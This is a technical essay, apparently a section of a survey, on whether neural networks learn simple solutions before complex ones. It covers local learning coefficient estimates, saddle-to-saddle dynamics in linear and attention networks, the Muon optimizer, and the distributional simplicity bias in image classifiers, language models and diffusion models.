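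Even the toy model of superposition has produced a conflicting result. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) describes a run with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, in which the loss weighted some inputs more heavily than others. The optimizer was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Between the start of training and step 250, the loss dropped and the estimated LLC fell by a factor of 3.3. This is weaker counterevidence than the late stages of the transformers, because the comparison begins with an untrained network instead of a plateau at a known solution. But it shows that whether the estimated LLC rises or falls in the toy model can depend on where training starts and how it proceeds.

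### What a rising estimate can show

A rise in the LLC early in training is weak evidence for the tradeoff, because many theories of learning would predict it. A network that has learned almost nothing may ignore much of its input, so many of its weights can vary without affecting the loss. Once it learns something useful, more of the weights have to take particular values, and the estimated LLC is likely to rise. A rise between two solutions that both perform well is more informative, especially if the reductions in loss per unit of λ also follow the order that the free energy formula requires.

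Estimates of the learning coefficient can be negative, which is impossible for the true value. This happens when the sampler moves from a poor solution to a better one, so that the average loss of its samples is lower than the loss at the starting point. It happened at the most degenerate 4-gons in the training plots of Chen and colleagues, who used the same sampler settings throughout because they couldn't know in advance which solutions a run would visit. The order of the estimates was still correct, but part of the jump from a negative value to a positive one may come from the sampler.

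To get better estimates, Chen and colleagues sampled separately around each known solution. They reduced the step size for the simplest solutions to a hundredth of the value they used for the 5-gon and 6-gon, and they discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the solution itself. Even then, the estimates were 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, although the exact value is 8.5 for both. A difference of about 1 between two estimates may therefore not reflect a real difference in complexity. Tuning the sampler separately for each solution is also much harder in a large network, where nobody knows the solutions beforehand.

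Hoogland and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout each network's training. They chose the settings by testing many combinations at the end of training and then checking some earlier points, because settings that work at the end can fail near the beginning. They also gave the data much less weight than the standard formula does, basing the weight on the size of one batch instead of the whole dataset. This lets the sampler explore a wider neighbourhood, so the estimate reflects how the volume behaves at a coarser error tolerance than the theory assumes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports settings for five experiments, with step sizes between 0.00001 and 0.003. Absolute estimates made with such different settings are hard to compare.

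The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the population loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Estimates made during training are still stable if the sampler stays close enough to the current weights, but Hoogland and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. They suggest that the estimator may effectively be measuring a different loss function, one for which the current weights are at equilibrium.

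The LLC can still be useful for finding transitions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a successful signature of a model's effective complexity that lets researchers observe developmental transitions. The transformer results support that use whether the estimate rises or falls, but the ordering prediction also requires the LLC to move in a particular direction. The evidence also comes from small networks, and Murfet told Filan that it remained unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large models.

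Taken at face value, any stage in which the loss and the LLC fall together is evidence against the claim that trained networks become more complex as they become more accurate. This happens in LR3, LR4 and the sorting network's last stage. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is harder to refute, because a large enough difference in the constant terms can let a complex, inaccurate solution dominate the posterior for a while. A decisive counterexample would be a training transition between two identifiable solutions in which the second had a lower loss, a lower λ and a constant term no higher than the first's, because no posterior switch could match it. The fall in λ would also have to persist across different sampler settings. The sorting network is a good candidate for this test because it has only one layer and its heads form arrangements that people can describe, but the constant terms of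 its solutions are still unknown.

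## Why would gradient descent follow the same order?

The shape of the loss surface is a separate reason for gradient descent to learn simple things first, and it doesn't depend on a posterior or a sample size. A network's loss surface contains saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. A network that passes close to one trains slowly until it drifts into a direction of descent. The loss then drops, and the network may slow down again near another saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In the networks they can analyse, the solutions near early saddles are usually simpler than those near later ones, even with unlimited data.

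### A network with an exact solution

The standard example is the two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another. A single table could represent the same rule, but training two changes how learning proceeds. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The network then has to learn only the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate components. Each component links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value s is the strength of the link.

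If the initial weights line up with these directions, the components don't interact. Let b and c be the strengths of one component in the first and second layers. The network reproduces the component with strength a = bc, and the component adds ½(s − bc)² to the loss. For very small training steps, gradient descent gives

τ db/dt = c(s − bc) and τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where τ sets the time scale. Each layer learns at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so when both are near zero, both barely move. If they start equal, they stay equal. Then a = b², and the two equations reduce to one:

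τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. At first a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a component with s = 3 reaches half its final value at about t = 1.33, and one with s = 1 does so at about t = 3.45. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4 per cent of its final value. Their combined loss starts at 5, drops quickly, slows near 0.5, and then falls to zero.

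The point b = c = 0 is a saddle. Close to it, the loss is about s²/2 − s·bc, so it falls if b and c grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The slow stretch near 0.5 comes from another saddle, where the network has learned the stronger component and the weaker one is still close to zero. The rank of the network's linear map is the number of components in use, and it goes up by one at each step.

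Real initial weights are random and aren't aligned with any particular direction. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that small random weights become aligned on their own during training. Early on, the part of the weights along each direction grows exponentially at a rate set by that direction's singular value. By the time the fastest-growing part is no longer small, it is much larger than the others.

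### Small weights and depth

The sequence depends on a small starting value. If a₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two components reach half height at about 0.56 and 1.10, and the weaker one is already a quarter learned when the stronger one is half learned. The components grow exponentially at first, and this phase must be long for a difference in their rates to become a clear difference in timing.

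The order also depends on having more than one layer. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studies a simplified model in which each component is a single weight raised to the power N, where N is the number of layers. With one layer, a component grows at a rate proportional to its distance from its final value, so all components that start near zero reach half their final values at about the same time, whatever their size. With two or more layers, larger components finish sooner.

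Gissin and colleagues call learning incremental if one component is nearly finished before the next has moved much. If that means the first reaches 90 per cent of its target before the second passes 10 per cent, and the targets are 1.1 and 1, then their equations for two layers require each weight to start below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small for any practical network. With four layers, a starting weight of 0.16 is small enough. In general, when the targets are close together, the starting value has to be exponentially small for two layers but only polynomially small for three or more. With targets of 3 and 1, two layers are enough if each component starts below about 0.007.

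The full path is known for the diagonal linear network, in which each input's coefficient is the product of its own two weights, u and v. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, let the initial weights shrink towards zero and speed up time to compensate. In this limit, the network stays at one saddle, then jumps to the next, until it fits the data. Each saddle is the best fit with certain coefficients held at zero. A step-by-step algorithm gives every saddle and the time of every jump. If many solutions fit the data perfectly, the path ends at the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

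The number of nonzero coefficients doesn't always grow along this path. In Pesme and Flammarion's example, the best solution has coefficients of −0.2 and 2. Training moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). While the second coefficient is zero, the best value for the first is positive, because it partly compensates for the missing second one. Once the second has grown, the best value for the first is negative, and the first has to return to zero before it can change sign. The second of the three jumps therefore improves the fit without increasing the number of nonzero coefficients.

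### Nonlinear networks

Zhang and colleagues extend the explanation to networks of hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image) or attention heads. They call any of these a unit and measure the simplicity of a network's current solution by how few units are needed to express it. Simpler solutions have fewer kinks in a ReLU network and need fewer heads in an attention model.

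The argument starts from the fact that a wide network contains narrower ones. If we take the best solution for a network with one unit and add a second unit whose weights are all zero, the gradient is still zero for many kinds of unit. But the extra unit usually offers a way to reduce the loss, in which case the small network's minimum becomes a saddle of the larger one. There are also paths between such saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the wide network behaves like a narrower one until something makes their weights differ.

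Two mechanisms keep training near these paths. In linear networks, as already described, the data make some directions grow faster than others. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, some heads grow faster than others because of chance differences in their initial weights. The simplest equation with this behavior is dv/dt = v². If two heads start at v = 0.010 and v = 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.038. One head grows while the rest stay close to zero, and then the process repeats.

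Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions from this distinction in simulations. Adding heads shortens the attention model's plateaus, while widening a linear network has little effect. The plateaus shorten because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them. If all the singular values are equal, a linear network learns every component in one drop in loss after the initial plateau, but the attention model still learns in steps.

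The pattern generally breaks down when large random initial weights start the network too far from the paths, although at intermediate sizes the solutions still become roughly more complex as the plateaus fade. It probably doesn't hold in general for networks with tanh units, whose response follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Their small weights line up in one direction early on, but this doesn't make the network equivalent to a narrower one, so nothing guides it to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for two-layer networks and rely on simulations and conjecture for deeper ones.

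*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses the escape from the saddle at zero. Along the fastest way out, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one, so each passes on little more than a single direction. The ratio between a layer's largest and second-largest singular values grows at least like the fourth root of the layer's position, so the bound for layer 16 is only twice as strong as that for layer 1. The first few layers may have higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues construct a dataset for which the first layer has rank two. They conjecture that progressively more dimensions pass through the middle of the network at later saddles, but their proof covers only the first escape.

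### Where the two orders agree

The posterior also favors the components of a linear network in order of decreasing singular value. Learning a component with singular value s lowers L by s²/2 if the output noise has variance 1. The increase in λ depends on how many components the solution already uses, but not on which one comes next. The component with the largest singular value therefore adds the least complexity per unit of loss reduction, so it has the lowest critical sample size.

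For example, a linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs might have to learn a map with singular values of 0.3 and 0.1. A rank-one map has 19 free numbers and a rank-two map has 36. λ is half that number, so it is 9.5 for the first solution and 18 for the second, if each is measured in a network just wide enough to express it. If we ignore the constant terms, the posterior starts to favor including the stronger component near n = 1,550 and the weaker one near n = 16,500. When gradient descent starts from a₀ = 0.001, the stronger component reaches half its final strength at t = 9.5 and the weaker one at t = 23.

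The components appear in the same order in training time as in sample size, but with different spacing. The weaker component needs about eleven times as many examples as the stronger one, but only 2.4 times as much training. Learning time grows roughly as 1/s, while the critical sample size grows roughly as 1/s². A staircase in training time therefore can't be read as a staircase in n, even when the steps come in the same order.

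### Where they part

Problems that are easy to specify but hard to search for separate the two orders. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider targets that depend on only a few of d inputs, where each input is +1 or −1 at random. Any such target is a sum of products of inputs. Compare

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both targets depend on the same four of the d inputs, and the network has to find which four. The first target is a staircase. A network can find z₁ from its direct correlation with the output, and once it uses z₁, it can find z₂ through the product z₁z₂, and so on. The second target is a sparse parity, which depends only on whether the number of −1s among the four inputs is even or odd. Any three of the inputs give no information about the output, so the network can't find them one at a time in the same way.

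Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap. For each ordering of the products in the target, they count how many new inputs each product adds and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value of this largest count over all orderings. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. It is also 4 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, because the longest product adds four new inputs if it comes after z₁z₂z₃ and six if it comes before.

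They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, using a new example at every step, needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step involves d weights per neuron, so total computing time grows as d^max(Leap, 2). At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with a product of k inputs is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), or about 0.001 for four inputs out of 100. The network must learn all four inputs at once from this weak signal.

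Their proof covers only two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, on normally distributed inputs and for a particular class of targets. It shows the saddle-to-saddle pattern only when the leaps get larger during training. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network with 300 neurons on 100 inputs, using a target whose products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 factors. The network learned the products in that order, with long plateaus in between.

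It takes few examples to determine a sparse parity. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four inputs out of 100, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 32 examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is about 0.001. A learner that could check every choice would almost certainly have found the right one by then, whereas gradient descent is conjectured to need on the order of d³ steps, which is a million for d = 100, ignoring constant factors.

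A Bayesian neural network would need more than 32 examples, because it also has to rule out functions that aren't parities. The free energy formula gives a rough upper bound on how many. A network with four ReLU units can compute the parity, and with 100 inputs it has 409 parameters. λ can't exceed half of that, about 205. Always guessing zero raises L by ½, again with noise of variance 1, so the ratio is at most about 409 and the switch comes by about n = 3,300, leaving out the constants.

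When the target contains a parity, gradient descent can also learn two terms in the opposite order from the posterior. Let the target be z₁z₂z₃z₄ + 0.2z₅. The linear term lowers L by 0.02 and raises λ by roughly 50, a ratio of 2,500, so it would enter the posterior near n = 25,000, long after the parity z₁z₂z₃z₄. Gradient descent would learn the linear term first, because it learns products with fewer factors first, and would then take a long time to learn the parity. The step with the smaller reduction in loss per unit of λ would therefore come first, which the slope condition rules out for posterior switches.

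The free energy formula accounts for the number of examples but not for the difficulty of finding a solution. Abbe and colleagues show that this difficulty matches a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms that learn by measuring correlations with the target, so it isn't specific to neural networks. Reusing examples should reduce the number needed, which they conjecture would then grow as d^max(Leap/2, 1), or 10,000 for the parity.

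### Changing the optimizer

The sequence of saddles is specific to gradient descent and may disappear with another optimizer. Developers have adopted a recent optimizer called Muon because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. Muon breaks the gradient of each weight matrix into components and gives them all updates of about the same size, regardless of how strong each component was.

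Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network, both layers of every component grow at the same constant rate, so their product grows as t² and reaches the component's strength s after a time proportional to √s. In suitable units, a component with s = 3 takes 1.73 and one with s = 1 takes 1, so the weaker component finishes first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. Training is fast because it avoids the saddles. In simplified attention, all the heads also learn at once.

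They also compared the optimizers in experiments. In one task, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats that all expressed the same four numbers, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Gradient descent found a shared representation of rank four and handled the unseen pairings correctly. The simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the others. In another task, small transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with stochastic gradient descent could count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly.

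Learning everything at once can also help. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, each marked with a pixel whose position also identified the digit. Gradient descent did better than Muon on unmarked digits when the pixel was faint, but worse when the pixel was bright, because gradient descent concentrated on the stronger feature, which was then the pixel. All the experiments are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues do not establish what happens at large scale, where training with plain stochastic gradient descent is unstable.

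These results are hard to reconcile with any account in which the posterior alone determines the order of learning. A solution's loss and learning coefficient depend on the model and the data, not on the optimizer, so the posterior's order is the same for every optimizer. If that order matches the order of gradient descent on a linear network, it can't also match Muon's.

### Complexity at a saddle

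We don't yet know whether the two theories describe the same thing for gradient descent with small initial weights. They can't yet be compared directly, because the LLC is defined at a minimum and the plateaus are near saddles. The loss falls in some directions from a saddle, so the nearby parameters whose loss is at most slightly above the saddle's fill a region that doesn't shrink to nothing as the tolerance does. The volume law then gives no useful exponent. Levine poses the comparison as an open problem for the linear network, where the whole path of training is known. Solving it requires first defining the right quantity, then computing it at each saddle, and then proving or refuting that it rises as the loss falls, as in the opposing staircases of the experiments.

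Levine suggests one candidate, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's in either direction. For a single component near b = c = 0, the loss differs from the saddle's by about s·bc, so the region contains the parameters with |bc| below ε/s. This is the cross-shaped region from the earlier example of a²b². Its area is proportional to ε · log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where bc = s, the loss is a quadratic valley and the exponent is ½. The exponent therefore falls as the loss falls, but the staircases require it to rise.

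The exponent can't grow much in larger networks either. On any path from a point with higher loss than the saddle to one with lower loss, the loss must pass through the saddle's value. Because the loss changes at a limited rate, it stays within ε of that value over a distance at least proportional to ε. The volume therefore can't shrink faster than ε, so the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle, however many components the network has learned. This definition doesn't look promising, though the open problem allows for others.

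Another option is to measure each saddle inside the narrower network in which it is a minimum, as in the comparison that gave 9.5 and 18. Those values do rise with each component, but this approach assumes much of what the comparison is supposed to test, because the analyst chooses the network's width, which largely determines λ.

As a numerical check, Levine also proposes running the usual LLC estimator along a simulated staircase. The estimate may turn negative near a saddle, as it did for some of the 4-gons in the toy model, so anyone running this check would have to separate the complexity of the plateau from the effect of the sampler descending to lower loss.

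## Do networks learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones?

Researchers can study the order of learning by testing which properties of the data a network uses at each point in training, without measuring the network's complexity. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023) that image classifiers use low-order statistics, such as means and pairwise correlations, before higher-order ones. They call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias, and later experiments have also found it in language models and image generators. The order resembles the one the free energy formula predicts, but a solution that uses only low-order statistics doesn't necessarily have a low λ.

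### What the order of a statistic means

For a set of greyscale images with 100 pixels each, the first-order statistics are the 100 average brightnesses, one for each pixel. The second-order statistics are the averages of products of two pixels, and there are 5,050 of them, counting each pixel paired with itself. The third-order statistics are the averages of products of three pixels, and there are 171,700 of them, again counting repeats.

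Higher-order statistics can contain information that lower-order ones don't. Suppose three pixels are each +1 or −1 at random, except that their product is always 1. Each pixel averages zero, as does the product of any two, so the first- and second-order statistics are the same as for noise. The third-order statistics differ, because the product of all three averages 1 instead of zero.

In text, the statistics that correspond to moments are the frequencies of n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. A unigram is a single token and a bigram is a pair. For example, suppose one variable is 1 when the first token is "the", another is 1 when the second token is "dog", and each is 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when the text reads "the dog", so its average is the frequency of that bigram. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves the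 general equivalence between n-gram frequencies and moments.

Higher orders may need more data because they have more moments to estimate. There are 34 times as many third moments as second moments, so if all are equally noisy, a learner that estimated every one would need 34 times as many examples to keep the total squared error the same. A learner that looked only for the few patterns that matter could need far fewer examples.

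### Image classifiers

Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained other copies of the network, with the same initial weights, on synthetic versions of the dataset, which they call clones. They tested every network on real photographs and recorded how long the accuracy of each clone-trained network matched that of the network trained on the real data.

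| Clone | What it preserves | Accuracy matches for |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one bell curve per class | Mean and covariance of each class | about 50 steps |
| Images from ten generative adversarial networks | Also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order structure | about 2,000 steps |

So for the first 50 steps, the higher-order structure of the photographs made no difference to the network's accuracy. The other two clones are less precise because no distribution can match the data up to third order and have no structure beyond that (meaning zero higher cumulants). Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use generated images that vary in realism, without an exact cutoff. They found the same sequence in four other architectures, including a vision transformer.

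They also found it in a ResNet18 already trained on another image collection, ImageNet. Its weights were large and strongly correlated at the start, whereas the theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics generally requires small initial weights. This ordering may therefore have partly different causes from the one in saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Refinetti and colleagues could analyse only one case, a single neuron that separates two classes of points. Its weights first line up with the difference between the class averages, then shift to allow for the covariance within each class, and finally respond to fourth-order statistics. The boundary between the classes stays a straight line, so the neuron learns to use higher-order statistics without computing a more complicated kind of function.

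Refinetti and colleagues also used this neuron to test the effect of sample size instead of training time. They trained it on datasets of different sizes and stopped each run at its best test accuracy. With few examples, it did equally well whether it trained on the real distribution or on a copy that preserved only means and covariances, but with more examples, it did better when trained on the real distribution. This experiment is closer to the setting of the Bayesian prediction than the others because it varies the sample size n.

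Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. If a network relies on low-order statistics, changing those statistics should change its answer, and removing the higher-order statistics should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

For the first test, they altered images of one class so that the group had the means and covariances of another class. They used optimal transport, a mathematical method that moves each image as little as possible. A human would still recognise an edited aeroplane, but after 1,024 training steps a ConvNeXt classifier assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited images to the class whose statistics they now had. Random guessing would assign 10 per cent to that class, and a network that ignored the edit would assign fewer.

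For the second test, they generated maximum-entropy samples, which are images that match the data's low-order statistics but are otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked early on images that matched only first-order statistics, and later and higher on images that also matched second-order statistics. On some datasets, networks early in training did better on images of independent random pixels than on real photographs.

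This ability later declined, often to below chance. The decline was small for handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits. A network may still have what it learned about low-order statistics despite the decline. Once it also uses edges and shapes, an image without them may not resemble any class.

### Language models

Two studies suggested a similar order for words. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that a network's predictions approach unigram frequencies, then bigram frequencies, and then move away from both. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that a small GPT-2 at first made grammatical choices like those of a unigram model and later resembled a bigram model more than any other n-gram model. However, it correlated even better with two restricted neural networks, one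 that ignored word order and one that used a window of five words. A match with bigrams therefore doesn't show that a network uses only bigram statistics.

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They generated artificial text that preserved only the unigram or bigram frequencies of the training data. The models predicted this text best between steps 64 and 256, reaching their lowest loss on the unigram text before the bigram text. Their predictions then got worse until about step 1,024 and later improved again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the later improvement to in-context learning, because by then the largest model's loss fell over the course of each artificial text.

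*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the most extensive study. It examined 1,418 saved models, including the Pythia family and 18 networks trained for the study, which covered three architectures (a transformer, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV). For nearly 78,000 words in sentences that didn't occur in the training data, the study compared each model's log-probability for the word with the log-probability that n-gram models gave it. The correlation peaked for unigrams first, then for bigrams, and so on up to n = 5. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlations with shorter ones fell, and they fell furthest in large models.

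The three architectures hardly differed. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 networks correlated at 0.93 or higher with one another at any given step. The order therefore seems to come from something these networks share, such as the data or gradient-based training. The main weakness of this evidence is that n-gram probabilities are correlated with each other and with how similar a word's meaning is to its context. That similarity also starts to predict the models' behaviour within the first 10 to 100 steps.

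N-grams also cover only adjacent tokens, and counting long ones in a large text collection takes too much computation. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, therefore studied many-body interactions, in which several tokens anywhere in a passage jointly affect its probability. They built a simplified transformer in which attention depends only on token positions and each layer's output is squared before it reaches the next. Squaring multiplies tokens together, so a network with m layers can represent interactions among at most 2^(m−1) + 1 tokens, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

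Rende and colleagues trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to rewrite passages into clones with interactions up to each limit. They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-type transformer, which fills in missing words, on the real stories and tested it on the clones. Until about step 6,000, its loss fell equally on all of them. On the 3-token clone it improved little after step 10,000, and on the 9-token clone it levelled off after about step 30,000. On the 33-token clone it was still improving when training ended at step 100,000. A small GPT model that predicted the next token gave similar results. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting procedure may have left some unintended correlations in the clones.

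A controlled experiment trained a simplified three-layer transformer on artificial sequences with four-body interactions. Its loss plateaued twice before reaching its minimum. The first plateau matched the loss of the best model with interactions between two tokens, and the second matched that of the best model with interactions among three. The layers learned in order from last to first. A two-layer version shows why. When all its weights are zero, the gradient for the first layer is also zero, so only the second layer can start learning, and it learns the pairwise correlations. Three-way correlations in the data can then make this solution unstable, in which case the plateau is a saddle point and the first layer's weights start to grow.

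### How many examples higher orders need

The gap between orders can be much larger than one would expect from the number of moments. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed that the number of steps online gradient descent needs depends on a property of the population loss that they call the information exponent. Each step uses a new example, so this is also the number of examples needed.

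Suppose the data have one special direction v among d dimensions, and the network has to align its weights w with v. Their overlap α is 1 when they coincide and about 1/√d when w is random, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The information exponent k is the order of the lowest-order statistic that reveals v to the network. The overlap at first grows at a rate proportional to α^(k−1). For k = 2 the rate is proportional to α, so the overlap grows exponentially, but for k = 4 the rate is proportional to α³, which is 0.001 at the start.

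A rough calculation turns this into a number of examples. With step size η and k of at least 3, the overlap takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps to become large. Meanwhile, each step adds random noise of order η, which builds up to about η√n after n steps. This noise has to stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so η can't be much larger than 1/√(nd). Substituting that value gives

n ≈ d^(k−1)

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning a second-order pattern in 100 dimensions takes about 100 examples, while learning a fourth-order one takes about a million. Except in the simplest tasks, the network uses nearly all of these examples in the initial search, and the rest of the descent is quick. The leap similarly determines how many examples the network needs to learn products of inputs.

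Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, extended this theory to image generators that learn by removing noise. They first trained a standard denoising network, a U-Net, on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it denoised real photographs no better than random images with the same means and covariances, but after that it did better on the real photographs.

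They then proved a similar result for a one-neuron denoiser trained on artificial data with two special directions, u and v. The data vary more along u than in other directions, so u can be detected from the covariance. Along v, values cluster around two points but have the same mean and variance as the surrounding noise, and the pattern can be detected only from fourth-order statistics. If the patterns along u and v are independent, the denoiser finds u with slightly more than d examples but can't find v with fewer than about d³.

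If the position along v is correlated with the position along u, the denoiser can also find v with only slightly more than d examples, provided that its initial overlaps with the two have matching signs. A low-order pattern can help the network learn a high-order one, much as the short products in a staircase function help it learn the longer ones. This may be common in natural images. A grey CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the cube of that is about a billion, far more than the number of images the U-Net had seen when it began to use higher-order structure. Bardone and colleagues conclude that the theory of isolated patterns can't explain such rapid learning.

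The proof also requires the neuron's weights to keep a fixed length. Without this constraint, many activation functions make the weights shrink towards zero, and the neuron never learns v. Wide networks trained with Adam can avoid this problem.

### Does a higher order mean a higher λ?

Connecting these results to the tradeoff requires showing that solutions using higher-order statistics also have a higher λ. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the estimated LLC rose both while the model learned bigrams and while it learned sequences of three and four tokens. That agrees with the tradeoff, but an early rise in one small network is weak evidence for it.

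Calculations for simple models show that λ can go either way. For an example in which it rises, reduce the two-layer network of Rende and colleagues to a single context value x. Its prediction is

ax + ab²x²

where a is the weight in the second layer and b the weight in the first. If the data have only pairwise correlations and follow a bell curve, the best value of b is zero. Near that solution, the loss grows with the square of any error in a but with the fourth power of b, so λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as long as a isn't zero. If the data have a three-way correlation that calls for a nonzero b, the loss near the new solution grows quadratically in both directions and λ is 1.

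The single neuron studied by Refinetti and colleagues is a regular model, so its λ is half the number of weights at any nondegenerate minimum, whichever statistics the solution uses. The neuron still learns low-order statistics first, so the distributional simplicity bias can occur even when λ doesn't differ between solutions.

The artificial data of Bardone and colleagues separate the two orders more sharply. Suppose that u has twice the variance of the noise and that the two clusters account for 80 per cent of the variance along v. For a Bayesian learner that models the distribution of the data, knowing u lowers the loss by 0.153 per example and knowing v by 0.172. In 100 dimensions, specifying either direction and its strength takes 100 numbers, so each raises λ by about 50. Ignoring constants, v enters the posterior near n = 2,250 and u near n = 2,560. The Bayesian learner therefore acquires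 v, the fourth-order pattern, slightly earlier, whereas online gradient descent needs far more examples to learn it because, as with parities, the search is difficult.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) links patterns in text to the LLC more directly. It applies the singular value decomposition to the probabilities of what follows each sequence, which splits the distribution into components called modes. Two tokens that occur only together, and always in the same order, form their own mode, with a singular value equal to the square root of the pair's probability. The same holds for longer phrases, so the strength of such a mode depends on how often the phrase occurs and not on its length. For example, an exclusive three-token phrase that makes up 1 per cent of the text has a singular value of 0.1, ten times that of an exclusive pair that makes up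 0.01 per cent.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates hardly respond to modes below a certain size. In effect, the estimate measures the network's complexity on data with the small modes removed. This may help explain why estimates are stable during training, even though the weights aren't at a minimum of the real loss. The weights may be closer to a minimum of the loss on the patterns already learned. The result also suggests measuring each solution against the statistics it uses, as in the example that gave 3/4 and 1. Giving the data more weight in the sampler brings rarer patterns into the estimate.

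It isn't clear that the theorem applies to real language models. The theorem requires the curvature of the loss to stay below 30 at the sampler settings Chen and Murfet used on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but an earlier study had estimated a maximum of 150 in a small image classifier.

### Frequent patterns first

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation in *Position*, a paper on the study of training. Networks may just favour patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, and these patterns happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. The apparent preference for low orders would then come from nature or from the way people collect data. They raise this possibility while asking whether the distributional simplicity bias has a common cause with spectral bias, the tendency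 to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, but they don't test it.

The idea is plausible for text because a bigram is at least as common as any trigram that contains it. Every occurrence of "of the house", for example, is also an occurrence of "of the". The n-gram experiments also average over thousands of words, so a network could learn a few very common trigrams before most rare bigrams and still match bigram statistics first on average.

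The tradeoff also predicts that frequency affects the order of learning. Learning a more common pattern lowers L by more, so a common three-token phrase can enter the posterior before a rare pair even if the phrase adds more complexity, as in the earlier example of two independent improvements.

But frequency can't fully explain what gradient descent learns first. In the artificial data of Bardone and colleagues, both patterns are present in every example, yet online gradient descent needs about d² times as many examples to learn the fourth-order one. Order matters independently of frequency when a high-order pattern has no low-order pattern to help the network find it. How often that happens in natural data is unknown.

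Researchers could separate these explanations using artificial text. They could generate text with a common rule that needs two earlier tokens and a rare rule that needs only one. The network should learn the rare rule first if order determines what it learns first, and the common rule first if frequency does. To separate frequency from the tradeoff, they would need a second pair of rules that are equally common and reduce the loss by the same amount, but differ in λ. If the network learned the rule with the lower λ first, even when that rule had the higher order, neither order nor frequency could explain the result.

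## Why does memorization come before generalization in grokking?

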